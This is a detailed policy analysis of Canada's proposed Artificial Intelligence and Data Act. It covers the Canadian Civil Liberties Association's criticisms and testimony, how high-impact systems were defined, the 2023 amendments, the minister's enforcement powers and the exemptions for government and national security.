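# Tamir Israel, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)

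## The bill, the CCLA and Tamir Israel's role

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian federal law on artificial intelligence in the private sector. The government tabled it in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27. The bill died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, which ends a session and any government bills still before Parliament. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), an independent rights organisation founded in 1964, was among AIDA's critics. It objected that AIDA left its key definition to later regulations, had no independent regulator and did not cover government or national-security uses of AI. Tamir Israel, a lawyer, now directs the CCLA programme that made these objections, but he did not write them. Three other people at the CCLA signed its 2023 brief to Parliament, and one of them testified.

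### What AIDA would have required

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, contained three proposed statutes. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-27 summary* lists them as the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), an act to create a data protection tribunal, and AIDA. The CPPA would have updated existing privacy rules for businesses, whereas AIDA had no predecessor. The bill passed second reading on 24 April 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, and went to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) for study.

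AIDA's scope was initially broad. The tabled text, available in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022), covered any technological system that processes data about human activities with at least some autonomy and produces content, decisions, recommendations or predictions. It listed machine learning and neural networks as examples, and the words "another technique" allowed for other methods.

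Other clauses limited the bill's scope. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) prints the original clauses alongside changes the minister proposed later. In the original, the duties applied to people who carried out a "regulated activity" in the course of international or interprovincial trade. A regulated activity meant handling data about human activities in order to build or use an AI system, or designing, developing, supplying or running one. Section 3 excluded federal government institutions, along with anything under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies.

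For the private sector, the bill set modest obligations for all AI and heavier ones for "high-impact" systems, an arrangement that the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin compared to the European Union's AI Act. One of the general obligations required anyone who used or supplied anonymised data in a regulated activity to have measures governing how they anonymised it and what happened to it afterwards. The firm noted that this appeared to bind even a company that only sold anonymised data to an outside AI developer.

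To illustrate the heavier duties, suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants for employers in several provinces. Section 7 would have required the company itself to assess whether the software was a high-impact system. If it was, section 8 required measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, and section 9 required measures to monitor whether that mitigation was carried out and whether it worked. Section 10 required the company to keep records of these measures and of the reasons for its assessment. Section 11 would have required it to publish a plain-language description on a public website, covering the software's intended use, the kinds of decisions or predictions it made and the steps taken against its risks. An employer who managed the software's operation would also have had to publish a description.

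AIDA defined the two things this work was supposed to prevent, "harm" and "biased output". "Harm" meant physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. "Biased output" meant output that treated someone adversely, "without justification", on a ground of discrimination that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. Output whose purpose and effect was to reduce a group's disadvantage did not count as biased.

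Media in Canada's *What's inside the new federal privacy regulations* lists two tiers of maximum fine: C$10 million or 3% of global revenue for breaches of the bill's duties, and C$25 million or 5% for the most serious offences. The lower tier covered failures such as not keeping records or not publishing a description. According to the bill's official summary, reproduced on openparliament.ca, the most serious offences were possessing or using illegally obtained personal information to build or run an AI system, and releasing a system whose use causes serious harm to individuals.

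### Statute and regulations

The tabled bill required companies to mitigate risk but did not specify how much mitigation would satisfy the law. It defined high-impact systems as those that met criteria in regulations, which did not yet exist, so it was unclear which systems would qualify. Sections 6 to 10 repeatedly required companies to act "in accordance with the regulations". Regulations could even extend the list of excluded government bodies.

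The distinction matters because a statute, and any amendment to it, needs debate, committee study and votes in the House of Commons and the Senate, while the federal cabinet (formally the Governor in Council) can adopt and later rewrite regulations without a vote in Parliament. The statute gives cabinet the power to make these rules.

The CCLA objected that AIDA left more to regulations than the technical detail that statutes normally leave to them. Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv (2023), in *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27*, argued that legislators and civil society can examine a definition in a statute and press for changes, but are largely shut out when it is made by regulation. They added that rights depending on a definition made by regulation are less secure, because the government of the day can easily revise it. Their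 claim that "there is hardly any law to amend" is overstated, since the bill already contained offences and a publication duty, but it fairly describes the high-impact regime, whose scope and standards were both still to come.

### Israel's career and the authors of the CCLA's case

Israel worked from 2009 to 2022 as a lawyer for a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), according to the university's *Tamir Israel*. Just Security's *Tamir Israel* describes him as the clinic's lead on privacy, net neutrality, electronic surveillance and telecommunications regulation. He then worked at Human Rights Watch. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *The Staff* now lists him as director of its Privacy, Surveillance and Technology Program, with the "detrimental impacts of artificial intelligence" among his subjects. His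 official biographies don't give a start date for the post, but he was writing for the association's website by 18 June 2025, five months after Bill C-27 died.

Israel's name is not on the brief of 12 September 2023. Daniel Konikoff, then the programme's interim director, signed it with Tashi Alford-Duguid, a staff lawyer, and Noa Mendelsohn Aviv, the CCLA's executive director and general counsel.

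### The brief of September 2023

The brief has 23 recommendations. The first nine concern the CPPA, the tenth concerns the proposed tribunal, and the other thirteen concern AIDA. Konikoff and colleagues sort most of the AIDA recommendations under the headings of harm, regulations and gaps. They allowed for the possibility that Parliament might scrap AIDA, but wanted it heavily amended if Parliament kept it.

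The brief first addresses the bill's definition of harm, which covered only losses to individuals, mostly of a kind that a court could measure. Konikoff and colleagues drew on the law professor Margot Kaminski's argument that risk-based regulation tends to discount harms that are hard to quantify, such as injuries to dignity or autonomy. They wanted AIDA to recognise privacy as a fundamental human right and to count "immaterial" harms, as the EU's proposed AI Act did. They also wanted it to cover harm to groups. A biased system may do damage that is clear across a population but very hard to prove in any one person's case.

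Their examples were Canadian. Clearview AI collected three billion facial images from social networks without consent, and Canadian police forces used its product. Cadillac Fairview, a shopping-centre company, gathered five million photographs of shoppers and analysed them for age and gender. Few of the people in those images could have shown an economic loss or a psychological injury, so the definition did have a gap. One of AIDA's offences dealt with illegally obtained personal information, but it would not have covered intrusive uses of data that a company had obtained lawfully.

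The brief is less persuasive on bias. Konikoff and colleagues wanted to delete "without justification" from the definition of biased output because they found it hard to imagine anything that could justify bias against a member of a disadvantaged group. Yet Canadian human rights law already accepts some adverse distinctions as genuine requirements of a job, such as an eyesight standard for pilots. Without the phrase, AIDA's definition of bias might have covered decisions that human rights law permits. Their stronger objection was that the bill did not define "justification", and a later regulation could have defined the term broadly.

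The brief covers the definitions of high-impact systems and justified bias under "regulations", and the lack of an independent regulator, the exclusion of public bodies, and transparency under "gaps". On transparency, Konikoff and colleagues called section 11 a good start but wanted it to apply to every AI system, whatever its impact. They wanted people to be told when an algorithm is in use and to be able to opt out of its use in decisions about them. A patient, for instance, should know if personal information is going into a diagnostic AI. They reasoned that people cannot complain about or sue over a system they do not know exists. Their recommendation went well beyond section 11, calling for explanations of how a system reached its decisions and information about its training data and accuracy. They wrote little about what this would cost the makers of trivial systems. Finally, they recommended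 annual reporting and periodic review by Parliament so that the law could keep up with the technology.

An appendix reproduces a petition that the CCLA launched in July 2023. Its eight demands overlap with the brief but are blunter in places. For example, it called for a moratorium on facial recognition in Canadian industries until a robust regulatory framework was in place, which none of the brief's 23 recommendations does. The petition had over 6,500 signatures when the brief was submitted, and Konikoff and colleagues offered it as a sign that the public wanted rights-based rules for AI. The signatures do show that several thousand people supported the CCLA's position, but people who sign an advocacy group's petition are not a representative sample of the country.

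### Konikoff's testimony

Konikoff appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) at its 94th meeting, on 2 November 2023, as one of seven witnesses from six organisations. The committee's *Evidence* (2023) records his opening statement in full. In his allotted five minutes, he asked for three amendments, which covered only part of the brief.

He began by calling for both the CPPA and AIDA to recognize privacy as a human right and protect equality against algorithmic bias. He told the committee that the bill frequently put commercial interests ahead of fundamental rights.

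He next addressed sensitive information, a term the CPPA used often but never defined. He was mainly concerned about biometric data, which facial recognition systems in policing and shopping malls rely on and often collect without people's knowledge or consent. He asked for a definition that expressly included biometrics.

The third request was about consent. Section 18 of the CPPA would have let businesses collect and use personal data without consent for various purposes, including a "legitimate interest" that outweighed the effect on the individual, and regulations could have added more exceptions. Konikoff called these carve-outs "an affront to meaningful consent" and said their effects could extend to AIDA.

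Most of Konikoff's statement was about privacy law. He mentioned AIDA's exclusion of national-security institutions in part of one sentence, listing it with the narrow definition of harm and the weak transparency rules as issues he had not had time to discuss. He called the exclusions "dangerous" and pointed out that these institutions often work with AI bought from private companies. He did not mention the missing definition of high-impact systems or the lack of an independent AI regulator, which the CCLA addresses in its written brief. He referred the members to the brief and to the petition, which by then had more than 8,000 signatures.

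Konikoff closed with a broader demand than his three amendments, saying that AIDA needed "fundamental rethinking" if Parliament was not going to scrap it, reset it or split it from the bill.

When members asked about the wording of a right to privacy, Konikoff welcomed the minister's promise to put one into the CPPA and called its absence from AIDA the biggest weak spot. He agreed with a Bloc Québécois member that people should be able to object to automated decisions, and suggested the EU's data protection regulation as a template for AIDA. When Ryan Williams, a Conservative member, asked the witnesses to rate AIDA out of ten, Konikoff first put it "south of five". After Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group gave it a two, Konikoff lowered his rating to two.

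Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal, said that the genie was already out of the bottle and asked how long a fresh start would take. Konikoff said he wanted to start over on AIDA or separate it, but not to start over on the CPPA, and he would not offer a timeline. McSorley said he believed the minister had said that AIDA's regulations would take until 2025 anyway. He said Parliament could use that time to hold the public consultation that the government had skipped.

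## Leaving "high-impact" to later regulations

The government deliberately left the term "high-impact" open in the tabled bill, which defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria in regulations that did not yet exist. Elizabeth May, a Green Party member, called this definition tautological and asked when MPs would know what the bill meant, according to openparliament.ca's record of a debate on the bill.

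### The government's case for flexibility

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), which drafted AIDA, gave its reasons in the *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, published in March 2023, nine months after the government tabled the bill. ISED argued that regulations could identify more precisely which systems needed oversight, fit with foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act (then still a draft), and change as the technology advanced. It also wanted to reassure researchers and companies, many of whom feared that regulation would be inflexible or stigmatise their field.

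OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the government tabled AIDA, and a definition fixed in June 2022 might well have missed general-purpose systems like it. But to address these systems in 2023, the minister proposed amending the bill itself, so leaving the definition to regulations had not provided enough flexibility.

ISED listed seven factors that it would consider in deciding which systems were high-impact:

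- evidence of a risk to health, safety or human rights
- the severity of the possible harm
- the scale of use
- the harm that had already occurred
- whether people could realistically opt out
- the age of the people affected, and imbalances in their economic or social circumstances
- how well another law already dealt with the risk

It also named some systems of interest, including biometric identification, online content recommendation, self-driving vehicles, hospital triage and software that screens people for jobs or credit.

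The list gave companies a fair idea of what the government had in mind, but it had no legal force, and ISED did not say how it would weigh the factors. A music recommendation service, for instance, has a huge number of users but rarely causes them serious harm, so nobody could have told from the factors alone whether it was high-impact.

ISED expected the regulations to take two years. It planned six months of consultation, twelve months of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft, and another three months before the rules took effect. AIDA would therefore have come into force in 2025 at the earliest.

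### The CCLA's case for a definition in the statute

The CCLA's brief begins with how much depended on the missing definition of "high-impact". Konikoff and colleagues wrote that people could only speculate about what the term meant. It might refer to the systems that did the most harm, affected the most people or were used by the most businesses.

AIDA also left the content of the duties to regulations. Konikoff and colleagues concluded that members could not propose informed amendments, which is what they meant by "hardly any law to amend".

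The text of the bill supports much of this. Section 36, which Austin and colleagues reproduce, let cabinet set the criteria for high-impact systems, the way companies would assess their systems and the measures they would take against risk. It also let cabinet decide what counted as "material harm", which companies had to report to the minister. Breaking any of these duties was an offence, so cabinet would have defined much of the offence. The brief does not make this last point, which strengthens the CCLA's case.

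The minister's office had said that the bill would provide "a flexible framework" for rules that could evolve with the technology. Konikoff and colleagues replied that having no regulations is not the same as being agile, and that businesses as well as individuals would benefit from having the fundamentals in the statute.

They went too far in claiming that regulation-making largely screens out civil society. ISED had promised nine months of consultation, and federal departments normally publish draft regulations for comment. Their argument is stronger when applied to legislators, who can comment on a regulation like anyone else but cannot amend it before cabinet adopts it. AIDA also did not require the government to hold the consultations ISED had promised.

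### Self-assessment, harm and bias

The missing definition also made self-assessment under section 7 riskier. The law firm BLG (2023) explained that anyone who designed, developed or supplied an AI system, or managed its operation, had to assess whether it was high-impact. A company that decided its system was not high-impact would avoid the heavier duties, and Konikoff and colleagues worried that some companies would use high-impact systems without identifying them as such. Their recommendation 18 was to have an independent third party do the assessment.

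The incentive was real, but outside assessment would have been expensive because section 7 covered every AI system within the bill's scope, including spam filters and stock-management software. The brief does not discuss the cost. A cheaper option would have been to let companies assess themselves against clear criteria and have a regulator check the doubtful cases. The tabled bill already required companies to record their reasons and allowed the minister to order an audit, but it lacked the criteria.

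AIDA's definition of harm covered only harm to individuals. Recommendations 12 and 13 would have extended it to immaterial and group harms, and recommendation 13 would also have counted biased output as a harm in itself.

ISED held that AIDA already dealt with collective harm. Its companion document described harm felt across a group as more severe, and presented the duty to mitigate bias as the protection for historically marginalised communities. That duty is a reasonable answer on discrimination, because a company cannot test for bias without comparing how its system treats different groups. But the duty does not cover collective harms unrelated to discrimination. A system that spread false information about the date of an election, for example, could damage the vote without treating anyone adversely on grounds such as race or sex.

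Making bias a form of harm would also have expanded the minister's power to order a company to stop using a system. Section 8 already required companies to mitigate both harm and bias, but the minister could issue such an order only if there was a serious risk of "imminent harm", and biased output alone would not have met that test.

The exception for justified bias also depended on regulations, because section 36(a) let cabinet decide what counted as a justification. Konikoff and colleagues feared that companies could use pre-approved justifications to disguise discrimination. They recommended deleting both the words "without justification" (recommendation 14) and section 36(a) (recommendation 16).

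An example in ISED's companion document shows why the bill needed some exception. Income often correlates with race and gender, but is also relevant to whether a person can repay a loan. ISED said a lender's system could consider income, but could not amplify the correlation or use proxies for race or gender to judge creditworthiness. Recommendation 14 would have put even this use of income in doubt, because AIDA's definition covered indirect as well as direct differences in treatment. Recommendation 16 is easier to defend, because removing section 36(a) would have kept the exception but left its interpretation to courts, which could have drawn on existing human rights law.

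Konikoff and colleagues looked to the EU's draft AI Act for a way to define high-impact systems. The draft banned systems that posed an "unacceptable" risk, such as those used for social scoring. High-risk systems had to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before being put into use. Limited-risk systems only had to meet transparency rules, and the rest faced no restrictions. Recommendation 15 asked Parliament to define high-impact systems by their potential for material and immaterial harm and to add similar tiers above and below them.

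*AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, by Tessono, Stevens and colleagues, also called for AIDA to ban social scoring by the state and systems that exploit people's age or disability. The bill banned no category of use in advance, and its offence of releasing a harmful system applied only once the system had caused serious harm.

### The amendments of autumn 2023

François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, told INDU on 26 September 2023 that he would propose changes, which he planned to table during clause-by-clause review, after the committee had finished hearing witnesses. Thompson and Rees-Jones recount in *Federal privacy law reform* (2023) that members objected that this would be too late to be much use and demanded the changes sooner. He sent an outline on 3 October, but Burns, Promislow and colleagues noted in *Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry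 of Canada Releases Proposed Amendments* (2023) that the legal wording was still missing. Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023) dates the full text to 28 November.

The CCLA had therefore written its brief before it could see any of the changes, and only the outline was available when Konikoff testified on 2 November. The House had approved the bill in principle in April without a list of high-impact systems. This sequence supports the CCLA's complaint about scrutiny better than anything in the brief.

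In a guide to the amendments, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) wrote that it had heard calls for greater clarity about which systems were high-impact. Under the new definition, a system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably be said to fall within a class listed in a schedule to the Act. The schedule had seven classes:

1. Decisions about employment, including recruitment, pay, promotion and dismissal.
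2. Decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, which type, at what cost and with what priority.
3. The use of biometric information to identify people, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind. Confirming someone's identity with their consent did not count.
4. The moderation or ranking of content on online platforms, including search engines and social media.
5. Health care and emergency services, except for medical devices that the Food and Drugs Act already covered.
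6. Decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a party to a case.
7. Assistance to police and other peace officers in law enforcement.

Cabinet could add, change or delete classes by regulation. It would first have to consider the risk of adverse impacts on individuals, the economy and society, including on rights in human rights treaties. It would also have to consider how severe and widespread those impacts were, the circumstances of the people affected and whether another law already regulated the use adequately. ISED pointed out that other Canadian statutes, such as the Hazardous Products Act, also have schedules the government can modify.

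The schedule met the CCLA's central demand, because Parliament would have debated and voted on the initial definition. It did less to make the definition hard to revise, since a later cabinet could have removed policing from the list without a vote, provided it had considered the required factors. Much of the detail was also left to later regulations. Six of the eight requirements a supplier had to meet before releasing a high-impact system referred directly to them.

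The minister partly addressed the CCLA's concern about self-assessment. He proposed to remove section 7, but companies would still have been the first to judge whether their products fell within a class on a published list. The AI and Data Commissioner, an official within ISED, could have demanded their assessment and disagreed with it in writing. The amendments introduced outside assessors for general-purpose systems, but only to check that those systems complied with the law. They did not give anyone outside government and industry the job of deciding which systems were high-impact.

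The minister did not change section 36(a) or the definitions of harm and biased output, which made the bill inconsistent. Cabinet would have had to consider effects on society when revising the list, and suppliers would have had to assess "adverse impacts", a phrase the bill did not define. But the duty to mitigate still covered only biased output and harm to individuals. Recommendations 12, 13, 14 and 16 were not met.

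The amendments also did not add a tier of banned systems. They did borrow from the EU's limited-risk tier by requiring operators to tell people when they were communicating with an AI system they might mistake for a human. This requirement applied to all AI systems except some labelled consumer products.

None of these changes became law. Speaking to INDU on 8 April 2024, a department official still described the schedule as a proposed amendment (openparliament.ca, 2024), and the bill later died in committee.

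### Two lawyers' views of the amended definition

Carole Piovesan, managing partner of the law firm INQ Law, was more sympathetic to the government than the CCLA was. In her testimony to INDU, reproduced on openparliament.ca, she supported AIDA's flexible approach and the proposed classes, which she saw as consistent with the EU's. But she said the bill had "major holes" and called the missing definition of high-impact its most striking omission. She wanted the definition to include both the list of classes and criteria like those in the companion document.

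Her suggestion would have dealt with a weakness identified by Barry Sookman, a senior partner at the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. In *Pulling the Plug on Federal AI Laws* (Macdonald-Laurier Institute, 2024), he objected that a system could fall within one of the seven classes without posing any risk of harm. The class for services was especially broad and could have covered everything from insurance to online shopping. According to ISED's guide, low-risk uses would need little mitigation, but Sookman replied that the guide had no legal effect.

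Sookman called the factors that cabinet had to consider before changing the list "a significant improvement". He added that they were not conditions, so cabinet could consider them and still regulate a harmless system. The EU Act as adopted is stricter. The European Commission can add a use to its high-risk list only if it is at least as risky as the uses already there, and either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change. A similar rule in AIDA would have kept the flexibility that ISED wanted while giving Canada's Parliament a say.

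Sookman and the CCLA agreed that AIDA gave too much power to the executive. Sookman called the tabled bill "nothing but a shell of a law" and argued that, even after the amendments, it lacked principles to guide the regulations. But Konikoff and colleagues thought the definition of harm was too narrow, whereas Sookman thought it was so broad that hurt feelings might qualify as psychological harm. Sookman also wanted existing bodies such as the Canadian Human Rights Commission to handle bias, and feared that strict rules would discourage companies from offering AI in Canada. A clearer definition of harm would have given both sides the certainty they wanted, but they would still have disagreed about how much it should cover.

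### A résumé-screening tool under three texts

The software from the previous section, which ranks job applicants for employers in several provinces, shows what these differences would have meant in practice. Suppose it gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history. Women may have more such gaps because of parental leave, so the software could disadvantage them without using sex as an input. ISED's companion document cites a résumé-screening system at a large multinational company that discriminated against women.

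Under the tabled text, the supplier could not have known whether the software was high-impact until the regulations appeared. It would probably have qualified, because ISED had named employment screening as a system of interest. But the supplier would have made the assessment itself. If it had decided that the software was not high-impact, it would have had to record its reasons, but not to mitigate the bias or publish a description. Whether the lower scores counted as biased output would have depended on what cabinet accepted as a justification. A rejected applicant might have suffered an economic loss, but would probably never have learned that the software had caused it.

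The amended text would have made the software high-impact, because the first class includes recruitment. Before releasing it, the supplier would have had to assess its foreseeable impacts, put safeguards in place, test them and write a manual for employers. An employer running the software would have had to arrange human oversight and let users give feedback. However, the public would have lost the supplier's description of the software, because the amended version required only the operator to publish one, while the tabled bill required both to do so. The question of justified bias would have remained open.

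The EU Act as adopted in June 2024 also lists recruitment software as high-risk, but with exceptions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) explains that a listed system can be exempt if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that only converted résumés into a standard format might qualify. The ranking software would not, because it profiles applicants by evaluating their personal characteristics, and the Act always treats systems that profile people as high-risk.

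The EU Act is less of a model for the CCLA's recommendation on independent assessors, because suppliers of recruitment software can generally assess their own conformity. Suppliers that follow harmonised technical standards are presumed to comply, according to the introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The introduction also describes a separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which public authorities must carry out before they use a high-risk system. A city government would have to complete one before using the software to hire staff, but an ordinary private employer would not.

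## Enforcement by the minister and the exclusion of government uses

The industry minister would have enforced AIDA's duties on suppliers. Sections 13 to 21 of the tabled bill let the minister inspect companies' records and order corrections, and section 33 let the minister delegate this work to an official in the same department. The CCLA wanted an independent regulator, and it wanted AIDA to bind government bodies as well as companies.

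### The minister's powers

The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) describes the minister's powers. The minister could have ordered a company to hand over its general records on AI, and more detailed records if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could cause harm or biased output. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had failed in its duties, the minister could have ordered it to audit itself or hire an independent auditor, at its own expense either way. The minister could then have ordered the company to fix anything the audit had found. The minister could also have ordered companies to publish information, other than confidential business information, or to stop using a dangerous high-impact system. Filing an order in the Federal Court would have made it enforceable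 as an order of that court.

The minister could not have fined a company under these sections. Only a court could have imposed the bill's large fines, after a criminal proceeding. The bill also allowed smaller administrative penalties, but cabinet would first have had to create a scheme for them by regulation.

The minister did not have to use any of these powers. Suppose a newspaper had reported that the résumé-ranking software from the previous section was marking down women. The minister could have demanded the supplier's records and ordered an audit, or done nothing. The bill gave rejected applicants no formal way to complain.

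Section 33, which Austin and colleagues reproduce, said the minister "may designate a senior official of the department" as AI and Data Commissioner, to "assist the Minister" with administration and enforcement. The minister didn't have to appoint anyone. A commissioner would have had only the powers the minister delegated, which could have included any power except the power to make regulations. The section set no term of office and no limits on dismissal.

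### The CCLA's objection and its remedy

Konikoff and colleagues objected that the minister and department that had drafted AIDA would also draft its regulations and enforce them. They thought this blurred the line between Parliament and the executive. The CCLA added in its petition that the same minister was responsible for promoting AI innovation.

These roles could conflict. A minister who had announced funding for an AI company might later learn that its product discriminates. Ordering the company to withdraw the product would be embarrassing, and under the tabled bill the minister could have let the matter drop without giving a reason. Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia, a digital rights group, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) that a ministry with a mandate to sponsor AI would face "a strong temptation to look the other way". AIDA never came into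 force, so this concern was never tested in practice.

Recommendation 17 was for Parliament to either write an independent regulator into sections 13 to 21 or have the minister share oversight of these orders with the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament. The petition went further and asked Parliament to transfer oversight entirely to the Privacy Commissioner, with extra funding.

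Part 1 of the same bill, which would have enacted the CPPA, supports the CCLA's case. It would have let the Privacy Commissioner issue binding orders to companies and recommend penalties, so the government was willing to have an independent officer enforce its new privacy law against the same companies that AIDA would have covered. But the Privacy Commissioner was not an obvious choice for all of AIDA's work. A self-driving car that brakes too late is dangerous whether or not it uses personal information, and investigating it requires expertise in engineering more than in privacy law.

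The CCLA did not say how Parliament should set up a new regulator. The *Brief on Bill C-27* (2023) from the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG) is more detailed. The ICLMG, a coalition of 45 organisations, formed in 2002 after Canada passed its first Anti-terrorism Act. It proposed that cabinet appoint the AI and Data Commissioner after consulting opposition leaders, and only with the approval of both houses of Parliament. The commissioner would hire staff independently and take over the minister's enforcement powers. Tessono and colleagues also wanted the commissioner to be an agent of Parliament, and proposed an independent tribunal to administer penalties.

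### The government's reasons and the 2023 amendments

Hemmadi (2023), in *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work—or a do-over*, reported the government's defence of its design, given by a senior official on condition of anonymity. The official said the law kept the commissioner in the department to be close to ongoing policy work on AI. The official also pointed out that not all regulators are agents of Parliament, citing the commissioners of competition and patents.

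The first reason has some force. In a new field, the people who enforce the rules soon learn which ones don't work, and they can tell colleagues in the same department more easily. The examples are weaker. Cabinet appoints the competition commissioner, whose powers come from a statute and who must persuade a separate tribunal to make an order in most civil cases. Under AIDA, the minister would have chosen the commissioner and delegated the commissioner's powers.

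By November 2023, the government had accepted part of the criticism. In its guide to the amendments, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada acknowledged concerns that the bill gave the minister too many powers and created a conflict between enforcement and economic development. The amendments would have given the powers in sections 13 to 15 directly to the commissioner and expanded them. The commissioner could have entered business premises, copied data and tested AI systems instead of relying on companies to audit themselves or hire an auditor. An audit could also have begun before a breach if there were reasonable grounds to believe one was likely.

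The amendments also gave the commissioner some protection from the minister. The minister could have asked for an audit, but the commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds for one. The commissioner would have published an annual report on enforcement and exchanged information with other regulators, including the Privacy Commissioner and the Canadian Human Rights Commission.

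However, the minister kept the power to order a remedy. In the résumé-software example, the commissioner could have tested the software and shown that it discriminated against women, but only the minister could have ordered the supplier to fix or withdraw it. The commissioner would still have worked in ISED, and if the minister left the post empty, its powers would have gone back to the minister.

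These changes made investigations more independent but left the final decision with a politician. One argument for this is that a minister has to defend an order in the House of Commons, while an appointed regulator does not. That argument is weaker when the minister decides not to make an order, because the public might never hear about the decision. Requiring the minister to publish reasons for rejecting the commissioner's findings would have solved much of this problem, even without a new agency.

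Sam Andrey, managing director of the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, co-wrote the report by Tessono and colleagues. He had asked INDU for two other changes, one to let people complain to the commissioner and one to let the commissioner conduct audits without first suspecting a breach. The amendments included neither, although the commissioner could have asked any company for its written risk policies. OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, which responded to the amendments, still listed the lack of an independent commissioner among the concerns of the Assembly of First Nations.

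### How AIDA excluded government

Three provisions kept government uses of AI outside AIDA. Under section 3(1), the act "does not apply with respect to a government institution as defined in" the Privacy Act. That definition covers federal departments and agencies, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), as well as federal Crown corporations.

Section 3(2) exempted any "product, service or activity that is under the direction or control of" the defence minister, the director of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) or the chief of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which collects foreign signals intelligence. Cabinet could have added anyone else "responsible for a federal or provincial department or agency". The section did not limit these additions to security work, so cabinet could have exempted the systems of a provincial health ministry.

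AIDA's basis in trade excluded most other government uses. Section 4 gave one of its purposes as regulating "international and interprovincial trade and commerce in artificial intelligence systems", and the main duties applied only to activities in the course of that trade. They therefore did not cover a city police force searching for a suspect's face.

Konikoff and colleagues paraphrased these provisions loosely, writing that AIDA did not apply to the defence minister and the two agency heads, "nor does AIDA apply to Canadian law enforcement". But section 3(2) exempted products and activities rather than people, so the exemption could have covered a private contractor's work for CSIS. It did not mention the police. The RCMP was exempt under section 3(1), which the brief does not discuss, and other forces were outside AIDA mainly because of the trade limit.

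The CCLA's recommendation 20 was to delete section 3(2). This would have brought contractors' products under AIDA, but CSIS, CSE and the RCMP would have stayed exempt under section 3(1). Recommendation 21 was to add public-sector uses to the statement of purpose in section 4, and recommendation 22 was to change the wording throughout the bill to match. Together they could have achieved what the CCLA wanted, but only if Parliament had read "throughout" to include section 3(1) and had also rewritten the trade limit.

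### Public contracts and exempted tools

The CCLA wanted AIDA to cover government because it considered the public and private sectors hard to separate in AI. Konikoff and colleagues accepted that Canada has separate privacy laws for each, but argued that public contracts help to shape private AI and that public bodies use tools they buy from companies. They feared that organisations would exploit unclear boundaries to avoid the rules. Their examples included the RCMP's use of privately acquired tools to investigate people's devices, and a case in which the misuse of facial recognition contributed to the immigration department's decision to revoke a Black woman's refugee status.

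These examples show that government uses of AI can do serious damage. They are weaker evidence that the exclusion's boundary was unclear, because in both cases a federal body clearly used the tool. Section 3(2) illustrates that problem better, because the bill did not define "direction or control". If a company adapted its commercial software for CSE, it was unclear whether the company would have been exempt for the adapted version, for the whole product or not at all.

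Tim McSorley, the ICLMG's national coordinator, focused on such products when he testified alongside Konikoff. In his statement, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he said that companies could build tools for security agencies without assessing them for harm or bias, which would create a "human rights and civil liberties black hole". He also asked what would happen if someone leaked or stole such a tool, or sold it to a government or company outside Canada.

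The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group expected the government to reply that AIDA would apply once a company put the tool on the private market. It answered that a company could develop a tool for a Canadian agency and then sell it in countries with weak AI rules. It also predicted that companies would press for weaker rules in Canada so they could repackage these tools for private customers.

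The point about foreign sales is doubtful because AIDA covered international trade. A Canadian company that sold its tool to a foreign buyer would probably have come under the law as soon as the tool left the agency's control. Leaks are a real gap, since a thief would not comply with AIDA. But the bill's duties concerned harm and bias rather than security, so they would have led to better testing of a tool but might not have made it harder to steal.

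The ICLMG argued more simply that, even without leaks, these tools can harm people when the agencies use them. It said the agencies' interests included facial recognition, surveillance, border security and data analysis, and that they had not revealed how they used AI or what they did to reduce harm. McSorley overstated the gap when he said that the exempt systems would face "absolutely no independent regulation or oversight". Canada has an independent review agency and a committee of parliamentarians for national security, but they mostly review what agencies have done, and neither is responsible for approving a contractor's software before an agency uses it.

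Secrecy is the obvious reason for an exemption. If CSE had to publish a description of a surveillance tool, its targets could learn how to avoid it. The ICLMG proposed in its brief that the commissioner send confidential reports to the minister and the security review bodies, and that Parliament receive a summary. With similar confidential reporting, Parliament could have kept AIDA's testing duties for security contractors while dropping the duty to publish.

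The EU's AI Act only partly supports the CCLA's position here. It applies to police forces and other public authorities, but not to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, criticised such exemptions in a March 2023 report that the ICLMG quotes. She wanted the EU's law to cover military systems and systems with both military and civilian uses.

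### The case for a private-sector law

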